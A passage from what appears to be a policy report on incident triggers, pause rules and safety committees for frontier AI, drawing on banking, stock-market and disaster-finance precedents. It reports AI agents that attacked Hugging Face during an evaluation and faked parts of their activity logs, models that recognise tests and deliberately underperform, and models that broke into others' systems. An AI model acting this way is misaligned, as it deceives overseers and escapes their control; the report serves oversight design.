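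The framework's designers ran this test themselves on incidents they had selected, and they acknowledge that other people might classify some of them differently. All ten incidents were already public, so the test gives little idea of how many false alarms the criteria would raise among the minor incidents that companies see every week. The test is more convincing as a way of finding gaps in current rules, where Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead people to miss incidents.

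An automatic trigger can act too late if it requires proof of harm for dangers that call for earlier action. It can also miss serious harm if it judges incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and a regulator looking at each image separately could miss how serious they were together. The EU's financial rules avoid this problem by requiring firms to group computer failures that share a root cause.

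Developers also cannot test whether some legal thresholds have been met. For example, they have no measure of "serious harm to a person's health" and often cannot see the person. Very exact thresholds can miss incidents that do real damage but fall well short of them. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds, including failures that affect more than 10% of users or last over 24 hours.

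The remaining pattern is harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the existence of such harm would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on an abnormal rise, much as banks tolerate a certain level of fraud and investigate when losses exceed it. This would first require agreement on what to count and enough data to know what is normal. Until then, each developer sets its own baseline and in effect decides how much harm it can leave unexplained.

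### The incident thresholds in California and the EU

The statutes mostly support these criticisms, though some details differ. For its reporting duty, the California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
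- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior do not count.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

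The duty to report stolen weights covers death and injury but not property damage. Gomez and colleagues include property damage, which comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. The duty is therefore narrower than they suggest, which strengthens their criticism. On the other hand, a theft or loss of control that injures one person is reportable, whereas they treat the figures of 50 people and $1 billion as if they governed reporting in general. They are right that the deception rule is the only one of the four that doesn't require harm.

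The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard that rule is to apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which all define these incidents identically. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception rule could apply, and they found each part of it uncertain. According to Mission Local, METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so KQED is wrong to state that the law expressly excludes the type of test OpenAI was running. The increase in catastrophic risk is probably the hardest part of the rule to prove.

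Arnold and Llerena object that developers may need an investigation to establish these facts, but a report is meant to start that investigation. To report an incident, an employee must first persuade the company's lawyers on several points. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the July incidents did not trigger the law and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. OpenAI publicly asked for changes to the law about a month after learning of the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

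The EU's AI Act also relies mainly on harm. According to a guide by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a "serious incident" under the Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues read this correctly, including the partial exception for fundamental rights, where a breach of the law may be enough on its own.

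However, the Act has separate reporting duties for different kinds of AI. Article 73, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents*, applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices. Providers must generally report within 15 days, or within two days for serious disruption of infrastructure. A "reasonable likelihood" that their system caused the harm is enough to require a report, but a serious incident must still have occurred. The European Commission's draft guidance on this article (2025) does not cover the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must instead report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

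The code of practice fills in the details for these models, and it comes closer to an event trigger than Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers the theft of model weights, without mentioning injury. But under the code, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The EU could settle this by adding the theft of weights to the Act's definition.

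### How many alarms are real

A good indicator can still produce mostly false alarms if dangers are rare. Suppose a developer examines 10,000 suspicious cases, of which 200 (2%) are dangerous. Its indicator goes off in 90% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones. That produces 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about 27% of the alarms are correct.

The developer could wait until two independent indicators of this quality both go off. Together they would catch 162 dangers (0.9 × 0.9 × 200) and raise about 25 false alarms (0.05 × 0.05 × 9,800). About 87% of the alarms would be real, but the developer would miss 19% of the dangers instead of 10%. Acting when either indicator goes off would miss only 1% of the dangers but raise far more false alarms.

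The best rule depends on whether the response is a pause or a shutdown. The table uses the invented losses from earlier: 50 units for a missed danger, 0.5 for a needless pause and 25 for a needless shutdown. A pause is again assumed to protect as well as a shutdown.

| When to act | Dangers missed, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total loss with a pause | Total loss with a shutdown |
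|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either indicator goes off | 2 | 956 | 17% | 578 | 23,988 |
| A single indicator goes off | 20 | 490 | 27% | 1,245 | 13,250 |
| Both indicators go off | 38 | 25 | 87% | 1,912 | 2,513 |
| Never | 200 | 0 | None | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A sensible rule would order a reversible pause when either indicator goes off and a shutdown only when both do. The developer does best under this rule, even though about five in six of its pauses will be needless. Ordering a shutdown on a single indicator would be worse than never acting at all.

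Nobody knows the true share of dangerous cases, but the rule can still work if the estimate is far off. If only 0.2% of cases were dangerous, a single alarm would be real 3.5% of the time and a double alarm 39% of the time. Those figures are still above the thresholds of about 1% for the pause and 33% for the shutdown.

A more serious problem is that two indicators may share a flaw. If the same team builds both tests with the same software, one bug can set off both. Suppose a shared fault triggers both indicators in 1% of safe cases, while each still has a false-positive rate of 5% overall. The share of double alarms that are real then falls from 87% to about 59%. A company would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a capability test and a record of what the model did on the network.

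These calculations also matter for blame. An official who personally ordered a pause after every alarm from a single indicator would be wrong nearly three times in four, and colleagues would soon stop trusting him. If the company publishes the rule with its expected rate of false alarms, he can point out after a false alarm that the rule is working as intended.

### Gaming, hidden evidence and unlisted dangers

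People who dislike the result of a trigger can interfere with the indicator. An evaluator might test a model without the tools that make it dangerous, or repeat a test until the model passes. If one clean result in three independent runs is enough to clear a model, a test that catches 90% of dangers on each run will catch only 73%. A rule that fixes the number of runs in advance and fails the model if it fails any run would remedy the problem of repeated testing.

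A developer might also avoid testing altogether. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment creates a duty to report, but the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have reason to skip them or do them badly. The European Commission's code reduces this problem by having developers set points at which they must run at least a light test, based, for instance, on time elapsed or computing power used in training. Test results may still be unreliable, because some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

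Gomez and colleagues observe that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of danger and have the least incentive to report it. In July, for example, Hugging Face could see the break-in but not whose agents were behind it. Outsiders can also find evidence that no developer's records would show. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaign in the paper's sample.

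Independent evaluators can narrow this gap if they get enough access. Signatories of the code must give some evaluators access to their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. This commitment does not cover models that a company uses only internally, and an unreleased model did most of the damage in July. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but normally only every three months, which is far too slow to trigger an emergency pause.

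A list of triggers also leaves out dangers that its writers did not foresee. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the government's register of risks from 2008 to 2020. The government's plans did not anticipate a disease that spread widely through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Mengesha and colleagues recommend preparing responses that would be useful in many emergencies. In a small pilot, they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked highly under most of the strategies they considered. They do not put much weight on this ranking.

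A company can do something similar by adding a general trigger for behavior that nobody expected, tied to a step that causes little disruption, such as stopping one test. A rule that applied only to unexplained activity would not have made OpenAI's staff stop the evaluation after the suspicious activity of 27 June, because they had an explanation for it. A better rule would require staff to stop a test whenever a model goes beyond what they have authorised, even if they think they know why.

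## What happened when automatic triggers were met

Regulators in other fields have used automatic triggers for decades, and several have gone off in real emergencies. Some went off too late to help, and one may have made the emergency worse.

### Banks that ran out of capital

American bank regulators once had wide discretion over when to take forceful action against a weak bank. That discretion, combined with a cooperative attitude toward banks, often left known problems unsolved. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 72 cases and judged that regulators should have been more aggressive in 37 of them. GAO's *Bank Supervision* proposed a "tripwire" system, in which specific unsafe practices would oblige regulators to act.

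Congress created a tripwire that year but tied it to capital, the cushion of owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before anyone else has to. The rule, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories. These were the levels until regulators raised some of them in 2013:

| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core ("Tier 1") capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, as a share of all assets | What follows |
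|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | No mandatory action |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Tougher restrictions |
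| Critically undercapitalized | Any | Any | Any, if tangible equity is 2% of assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank has to pass all three tests to stay in the top two categories, and failing one is enough to drop it lower.

The financial crisis was the rule's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money, although the rule's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% at the 25 banks that failed without setting off the trigger. After GAO adjusted for the banks' earlier condition, the rule seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

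Capital falls late in a bank's decline because losses on bad loans reduce it only when the bank recognises them. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two or fewer quarters. Many also fell too fast to pass through each capital category in turn. Of the failed banks that set off the trigger, 40% were already significantly or critically undercapitalized when they first faced action under the rule. Regulators told GAO that the rule was not designed for such a steep downturn.

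The trigger level was also badly matched to the response. A plan to raise more capital costs far less than closing a bank, so slight evidence of trouble should be enough to require one. But the banks that reached even the mildest of the three bottom categories were already in deep trouble. Of all 569 banks, only 30 were open, adequately capitalized and off the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period. Some of the 30 may have recovered because of the rule, so 30 is not an exact count of false alarms. Still, a trigger for such an inexpensive step should catch many more banks that turn out to be fine.

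Regulators usually had earlier warnings. GAO found that, of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onward, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from the watch list to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% had received none until the last 90. Regulators acted faster as the crisis went on, and those shares fell to about 22% and 8% for later failures.

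GAO's earlier review, published in 2007, was more favorable. GAO found that in most of the cases it examined, regulators had responded to a bank's problems before its capital fell below the trigger. But those were good years. No banks failed between June 2004 and January 2007, and supervisors had fewer banks to deal with.

Other indicators would have given more time. At the end of 2007, bad loans were 3.18% of assets at the banks that later failed and 1% at comparable healthy banks. GAO built a statistical model from such indicators. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without setting off the capital trigger, and 3% for healthy banks. This is weaker evidence than a real forecast because GAO tested the indicators on a crisis it already knew about, but researchers had identified most of them in the 1990s.

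GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that did not depend on capital. The regulators raised the capital levels in 2013, but as of June 2015 they were still considering the other triggers, and GAO reported no further action on them.

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, at an estimated cost to the Deposit Insurance Fund of $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified concerns at the banks as early as 2018 but had not escalated them in time. Between 2019 and 2021 Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks. A trigger that went off when a bank doubled in size within two years would have caught both, but that threshold is chosen in hindsight, and nobody knows how many sound banks it would also have caught. Regulators began enforcement at Signature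 on 11 March 2023, the day before it failed, according to GAO's *After 2023 bank failures, here's our roadmap*.

The Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for deciding when a concern should lead to an enforcement action. The other regulator involved, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), changed its guidance after the failures to require examiners to "consider" escalating a problem that a bank has left uncorrected. Examiners can comply without escalating, and FDIC officials have said they intend to make escalation the expected course. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted on the request for triggers based on measures other than capital, and in August the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures.

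### Stopping the stock market

A market circuit breaker halts trading in every stock when prices fall by a set percentage in a day. The halt is meant to give buyers time to appear and traders time to work out what is happening. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13% below. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can happen in the last 35 minutes of trading. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

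The 7% trigger went off four times in March 2020 as COVID-19 spread. The index reached it within six minutes of the opening on 9 and 12 March, within two seconds on 16 March, and at almost 1 p.m. on 18 March. Computers sent out the halt messages, and trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities. Staff at the main futures exchange still stopped trading by hand, after hearing about the halt on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during those delays.

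Exchanges had rehearsed for the halts. The systems that distribute market data run circuit breaker tests four times a year. Stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt, when everyone had recent practice. An emergency pause at an AI developer would depend on people and software that may never have carried one out.

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without doing harm. The exchanges and large trading firms that made up the group were judging rules the exchanges had adopted. The report's main evidence is that price quotes became less volatile after each halt, which might have happened anyway, since extreme volatility tends to subside. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group to address this problem. It found that volatility and the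 cost of trading rose immediately after the market reopened, but so did trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. It concluded that the halts helped on balance.

China's experience was much worse. Its circuit breaker began operating on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. According to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), falling prices triggered the breaker that afternoon and plunged again when trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. DW reported that prices took one minute to reach the 7% limit after the first halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), a bulletin from the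 Bank of Finland, admitted that the rule had amplified volatility.

A rule like this can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Suppose a trader expects to lose 3% if the market closes before he can sell, and 1% if he sells immediately at a poor price. He will sell immediately once he thinks the chance of a closure is above one third. His sale pushes the index closer to the trigger, which makes a closure more likely and gives other traders more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. The finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) summarises his argument that traders trade earlier to beat the halt, which can make prices more variable.

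The distance between the levels probably mattered a great deal. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would stop traders from selling until the next day. In the American system, that would take a further fall of 13 points, and the level in between would only halt trading for another 15 minutes. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the Chinese levels were too low and too close together.

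The general strength of the magnet effect is unsettled. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports the effect in Chinese data, but *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) notes that researchers have not reached a consensus and that one study of bond futures found that prices tended to reverse instead. Much of this research concerns limits on single stocks, where a trader can still sell something else.

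The American halts don't settle whether thresholds act as magnets, with traders rushing to sell before a halt, either. The MWCB Working Group points out that on 16 March the index fell 12.18% and then turned back just short of the 13% level, which is decent evidence against a magnet there. The evidence is weaker at 7%, because three of the four halts came almost at the opening, after futures had already fallen as far as their overnight limits allowed, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the businesses that run these rules, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, while the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Nobody knows what would happen near 20%, where the American market would close for the day, because the index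 has not come near it under the present rules.

American exchanges had earlier made the same mistake as China. They introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day, and set the levels at falls of 250 and 400 points. These were 12% and 19% of the index at the time, but became smaller percentages as it rose. The exchanges later raised the levels to 350 and 550 points, but the first halt, on 27 October 1997, still came after a fall of only 4.54%. When trading resumed, the index dropped through the second level and the market closed early. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, noted that the index had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. The industry decided that the levels had been too low and too close together, and that this might have added to the selling.

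In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the levels at 10%, 20% and 30%. On 6 May 2010 prices fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering any of them, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered the levels to the present ones. It took two bad days and 24 years to arrive at a rule that worked tolerably in 2020. AI developers will have fewer chances to learn this way. A fixed threshold can also become outdated, because a score on a fixed set of tasks can come to mean something different as models and tools improve.

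The magnet effect has a counterpart in banking, where it is mostly helpful. According to FDIC officials, banks often hold more capital than the rule requires to stay well above the trigger. But some industry representatives told GAO that investors may avoid a bank close to the trigger, because a closure would wipe out their investment. An AI developer near a threshold could likewise add safeguards early or rush a release before the next test is due, depending on which the rule makes easier.

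### Pandemic insurance and flood money

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility used triggers to release money. Part of it was insurance. Investors earned interest for taking on the risk, and lost their money to poor countries if an outbreak met conditions in the contract, including a minimum number of deaths and spread to more than one country. Investors needed exact conditions to judge their risk, but those conditions excluded some outbreaks where help was plainly needed. The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, the second deadliest on record, because too few people died across the border. It did pay for COVID-19, but only after the virus had spread around the world.

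Critics called the conditions too strict and too slow, and the World Bank did not renew the facility. In its defense, catastrophe insurance does not have to pay out early to be useful, and a separate pot of cash, which officials could release with more discretion, did help in Congo. But the facility's promoters had presented it as a way to stop outbreaks before they became pandemics. That required an event trigger, because a harm trigger based on deaths in two countries is met too late.

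Humanitarian agencies have tried the opposite approach with floods and storms. In forecast-based funding, they agree in advance which forecast will release money and what the money will buy. In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh released United Nations funds, and the World Food Programme sent cash to households along the Jamuna river, mostly before the water peaked. Researchers later found that households that got the money were less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood than similar households that got none.

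The scheme clearly got aid to people earlier than a response that waits for damage reports. It is harder to tell how much the earlier timing helped, because the main comparison was between cash and no cash, and cash helps a poor family at almost any time. Agencies that use forecast-based funding can also estimate how often a forecast will be wrong from decades of river records, an advantage that AI triggers lack. A false alarm is also unlikely to cause a scandal, because it gives poor families money they did not need for a flood.

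### What AI developers did with their own commitments

Developers' if-then commitments have a much shorter record. Mengesha (2026) writes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards and firm promises to halt or withhold a release if those safeguards are missing.

In the best-known cases, companies acted without being sure that a trigger had been met, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the model was. It took the same precaution over hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level on OpenAI's scale, and it paused internal work on Astra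 that did not meet stricter controls.

All four triggers were met before anyone had shown that the model in question could do serious damage. OpenAI concluded a few weeks later that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the August precaution looks right, at least by the company's own assessment. It is hard to tell whether the other three triggers were false alarms.

None of the four stopped the product. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex all went on sale with additional safeguards, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in September with its most advanced hacking help blocked for ordinary users. This is how a doubt trigger ought to work, but it makes these cases weak evidence of whether a company would obey a trigger that seriously hurt its business.

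Anthropic's pledge to pause was an automatic trigger, but the company dropped it in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Without a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic would no longer commit to stopping, and it relied instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. As far as the public record shows, the pledge had never forced Anthropic to stop training a model.

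Anthropic's fear that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a short pause. The leading American developers are only a few months apart, so any of them can nearly always say that its lead is too small to allow a pause. If they all reason this way, none of them will pause, however dangerous the models become.

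Critics, including METR's policy director, also worried about losing the clear line. Anthropic did pause several kinds of work in 2026 without a pledge requiring it to, which counts somewhat in its favor. But it made most of those pauses after its models had already broken into other people's systems or misbehaved in training, and the pledge was meant to make it stop before that.

Anthropic's old promise was also conditional, since the company had already noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. Mengesha credits the company for disclosing this condition but calls it a relaxation of its commitments. He expects companies in general to resist fixed triggers, because they expose managers' trade-offs and remove flexibility that managers may want when a competitor gets ahead. False alarms add to the pressure to loosen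 the triggers.

Mengesha's remedy is a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file dated plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger was met and it did nothing. A bond would make breaking a promise expensive, but it would also give companies another reason to promise very little, unless an outside panel judged the plans and good ones earned a valuable reward. He suggests access to public computing power or government contracts as the reward.

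### Who can rewrite the rule

Most of the rules that lasted imposed only a short interruption or a small burden. The American exchanges kept a 15-minute halt, while the Chinese regulator abandoned a rule that had closed the market for the day twice in a week. Anthropic kept its practice of adding safeguards when in doubt but dropped its promise to pause. One exception is the American requirement to close a critically undercapitalized bank, which is drastic but has survived since 1991. Congress put that requirement in a statute, so regulators cannot remove it.

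Mistakes in a rule last longer when the rule is hard to change. GAO has been calling capital a late indicator for 35 years, and the law still relies on it. The Chinese regulator, by contrast, could correct its mistake in an evening. The first thresholds for AI will surely be wrong somewhere, so it may be better to let a regulator adjust them on short notice but keep the duty to respond in the statute. If a company could change neither the thresholds nor the duty by itself, it would have less room to drop a promise just before keeping it became burdensome.

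### Whether anyone escaped blame

None of the studies of these triggers tested whether people who followed the rule were blamed less than people who used their own judgment. This is a large gap, since shifting blame is one of the main reasons to have an automatic trigger.

Bank regulators do describe such an effect. They told GAO that the rule empowers state officials to close failing banks, often against significant pressure to give the banks more time, and provides a road map for doing it. In American Banker's *GAO becomes bank ally in claiming regulators too focused on capital levels*, the Federal Reserve's director of banking supervision conceded that the rule did not prevent losses to the insurance fund, but said it helped regulators act consistently against banks that were no longer viable. Regulators' accounts are relevant because they are the people the rule would protect, but they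 also had an interest in keeping a power they found useful.

The delays before the trigger fit the same account. GAO's figures show that supervisors had banks on watch lists for a year or more and often took no enforcement action until the end, as one would expect if acting early exposed them to complaints and waiting did not. But the figures don't show why supervisors waited. They may equally have believed that the banks would recover, or preferred to work with managers they knew.

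In China, no individual had decided to close the market on 7 January, and critics blamed the rule and the people responsible for it. The regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but accepted, according to Fortune, that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect". This is what we would expect if a trigger moves blame from the person who applies a rule to those who wrote it, but it is a single case, and there was no duty officer to blame in the first place.

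Researchers could use the bank rule to test whether automatic triggers protect officials from blame. Regulators generally have to close banks that fall below the 2% level, but they have more choice about banks just above it. Researchers could compare how often officials who closed banks just below and just above that level later faced lawsuits, hostile hearings or stalled careers. If the rule protects officials, those who closed a bank at 1.9% should have faced these problems less often than those who closed one at 2.1%.

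## Giving the decision to a committee

Even with an automatic trigger, someone has to certify that a model has reached the trigger level, approve or refuse overrides, and deal with dangers the trigger doesn't cover. A company or government can give these jobs to a committee, which spreads the blame and pools what its members know. The committee's rules strongly affect whether it acts earlier than a single official would.

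### The committee's rules

A committee can either decide or advise, and its advice changes the blame that the decision-maker faces. The official in the earlier example expects 4 units of blame for a false alarm and 6 for a missed warning, so he acts once the probability of a real emergency reaches 40%. If a committee recommends an alarm, and this cuts his blame for a false alarm to 2 and raises his blame for a missed warning to 9, he acts at 18%. If it recommends waiting, and his blame becomes 6 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed warning, he waits until 67%. An advisory committee therefore makes him act sooner if it is bolder than he is and later if it is more timid. A committee that decides for itself avoids this problem, but an inquiry may then struggle to hold any one person responsible.

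The committee's members need to understand the evidence, and at least some of them should lose nothing if a release is delayed. Five engineers from one team know a great deal but tend to make the same mistakes. An outsider is less likely to make them, though may take longer to understand a test result.

The power to convene the committee is easy to overlook. If only the chief executive can call a meeting, he can stop the committee from raising an alarm without having to vote against it. It would be safer to let the duty safety officer or any single member call a meeting, or to make meetings automatic when a trigger is met, since needless meetings do little harm.

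Publishing each committee member's vote exposes that member to blame for both kinds of mistake. A secret ballot protects members who follow the evidence, but it also protects those who vote as their employer wishes. As a compromise, the committee could publish the count immediately and keep the names for a later inquiry. No voting procedure removes the legal risk. Italian prosecutors charged members of an expert commission after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009.

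The rules also need a default for when members cannot meet or agree. OpenAI gives its duty staff 30 minutes to show that a serious flag is false, and few committees could assemble in that time. The duty officer therefore needs the power to order a reversible step alone, with the step standing until the committee meets. If work continues after a tie or without a quorum, members who oppose a pause can block it by not attending. Making a short pause the default removes that advantage. A shutdown ordered by a government might also need a court's approval, in which case the rules must cover what happens while the court deliberates.

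### How many votes should raise the alarm

Suppose a committee has five members who judge the evidence independently. Each recognises a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time. If k votes are enough to escalate, the chance of an escalation is:

P(at least k votes) = Σ C(5, j) sʲ (1 − s)⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 5

Here s is 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is absent, and C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the five members. With a one-vote rule, the committee misses a real danger only if all five members miss it, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

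The table shows the total losses for 10,000 cases, 200 of them dangerous, based on the same invented figures as before: 50 units for a missed danger, 0.5 for a needless pause and 25 for a needless shutdown. The pause is again assumed to protect as well as the shutdown.

| Votes needed | Real dangers caught | False alarms, as a share of safe cases | Total loss with a pause | Total loss with a shutdown |
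|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% | 3,319 | 164,743 |
| 2 | 97% | 26% | 1,595 | 64,674 |
| 3 | 84% | 6% | 1,915 | 15,821 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% | 4,751 | 6,364 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% | 8,321 | 8,398 |

A simple majority does better than any one member because it pools the members' knowledge. It catches 84% of dangers instead of 70% and raises false alarms in 6% of safe cases instead of 20%.

The committee does best when it requires two votes for a pause and four for a shutdown. When exactly two members see danger, the chance that it is real is only 1.3%, but a pause is worthwhile above about 1%. A shutdown is justified only if the chance is at least 33%. The chance is 11% when three members see danger and 53% when four do.

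A committee can also require fewer votes to start a pause than to extend it. Suppose two votes start a two-week pause and three extend it. If the members use the two weeks to investigate, each might then recognise a real danger 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Assuming their mistakes in the second vote are unrelated to those in the first, the committee would start and extend the pause in 96% of cases with a real danger and 0.03% of cases without one. Requiring unanimity to start a pause would produce equally few lasting false alarms, but the committee would miss 83% of real dangers.

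This arrangement passes both tests fairly well, but it causes a short, needless pause in about a quarter of safe cases. It depends on the members learning something during the pause. If they repeat their first votes, the pause continues in 84% of dangerous cases and 6% of safe ones, just as if the committee had required three votes from the beginning.

### Shared information and group pressure

These figures are too optimistic if the members rely on the same information. Suppose that half the time all five follow one evaluator's report, which is as accurate as any single member, and the other half they judge independently. The two-vote rule then catches 83% of dangers instead of 97%, and the false alarm rate under unanimity rises from 0.03% to 10%.

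A unanimous all-clear is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems when committee members rely on the same information. If a danger has a 10% chance of being real and five members independently see nothing wrong, the chance falls to 0.08%. If they all relied on the same report, it falls only to 4%, which is still high enough to justify a pause.

Committee members may agree because of pressure rather than independent judgment. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that standard models of voting assume independent judgments, and that unanimity is hardest to trust when someone may have gained improper influence over the judges. It gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if the judges voted unanimously to convict. It treats a lone dissent as evidence that the others were free to disagree. In an AI company the pressure usually favours release, so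 a unanimous vote that a model is safe is more suspect than a unanimous vote that it is unsafe, especially if every voter's bonus depends on the launch.

Discussion can do similar damage without any bad intent. If members in the minority always give way before the vote, every voting rule produces the same results as majority rule. A committee that adopted a two-vote rule to catch 97% of dangers would then catch only 84%. Asking members to write down their judgments before they talk would preserve the minority's view, and members could still change their minds afterwards.

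### Whom people blame when someone else decides

Handing over a decision can shift much of the blame for it. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested this with groups of four students in Zurich. One student could split 20 points equally or choose an unfair split that gave him and a second student 9 points each and the other two 1 point each. In some versions, he could instead leave the choice to the second student. One of the two students who stood to lose from the unfair split could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

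Students who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second student chose it, they lost only 1.31 points, while the second student lost 3.96. Students anticipated this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% did when it was not. When other students played the game ten times, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and the punishers did not learn to blame delegators more.

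The blame shifted between the two students but did not shrink overall, since together they lost 5.02 points when the first chose the unfair split and 5.27 when the second did. A chief executive who hands a decision to a committee may therefore protect himself mainly by exposing its members to blame, and they have the same reasons to be timid as he had.

In another version, the student could leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. Students who let the die decide lost 2.98 points when it picked that split, compared with 4.64 for choosing the split directly. Delegating to the die thus reduced the punishment by about a third, compared with about two thirds for delegating to a person. This is also relevant to automatic triggers, since a rule cannot take the blame as a person can. The comparison is loose, however, because a good trigger, unlike a die,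 responds to the evidence.

Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment tested how people blame greed. Everyone knew which split was unfair, and the second student gained as much from it as the first. An official who raises a false alarm has made an honest mistake under uncertainty, which people may judge more leniently no matter who made it. The experiment also gave the decision to one other person, so it did not test how people blame a committee.

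### Whether members still feel responsible

Groups can also make people feel that their own choices do not matter. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 participants, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to let a healthy mouse be gassed. Participants learned afterwards that these were surplus mice bred for research, which the laboratories would have killed anyway.

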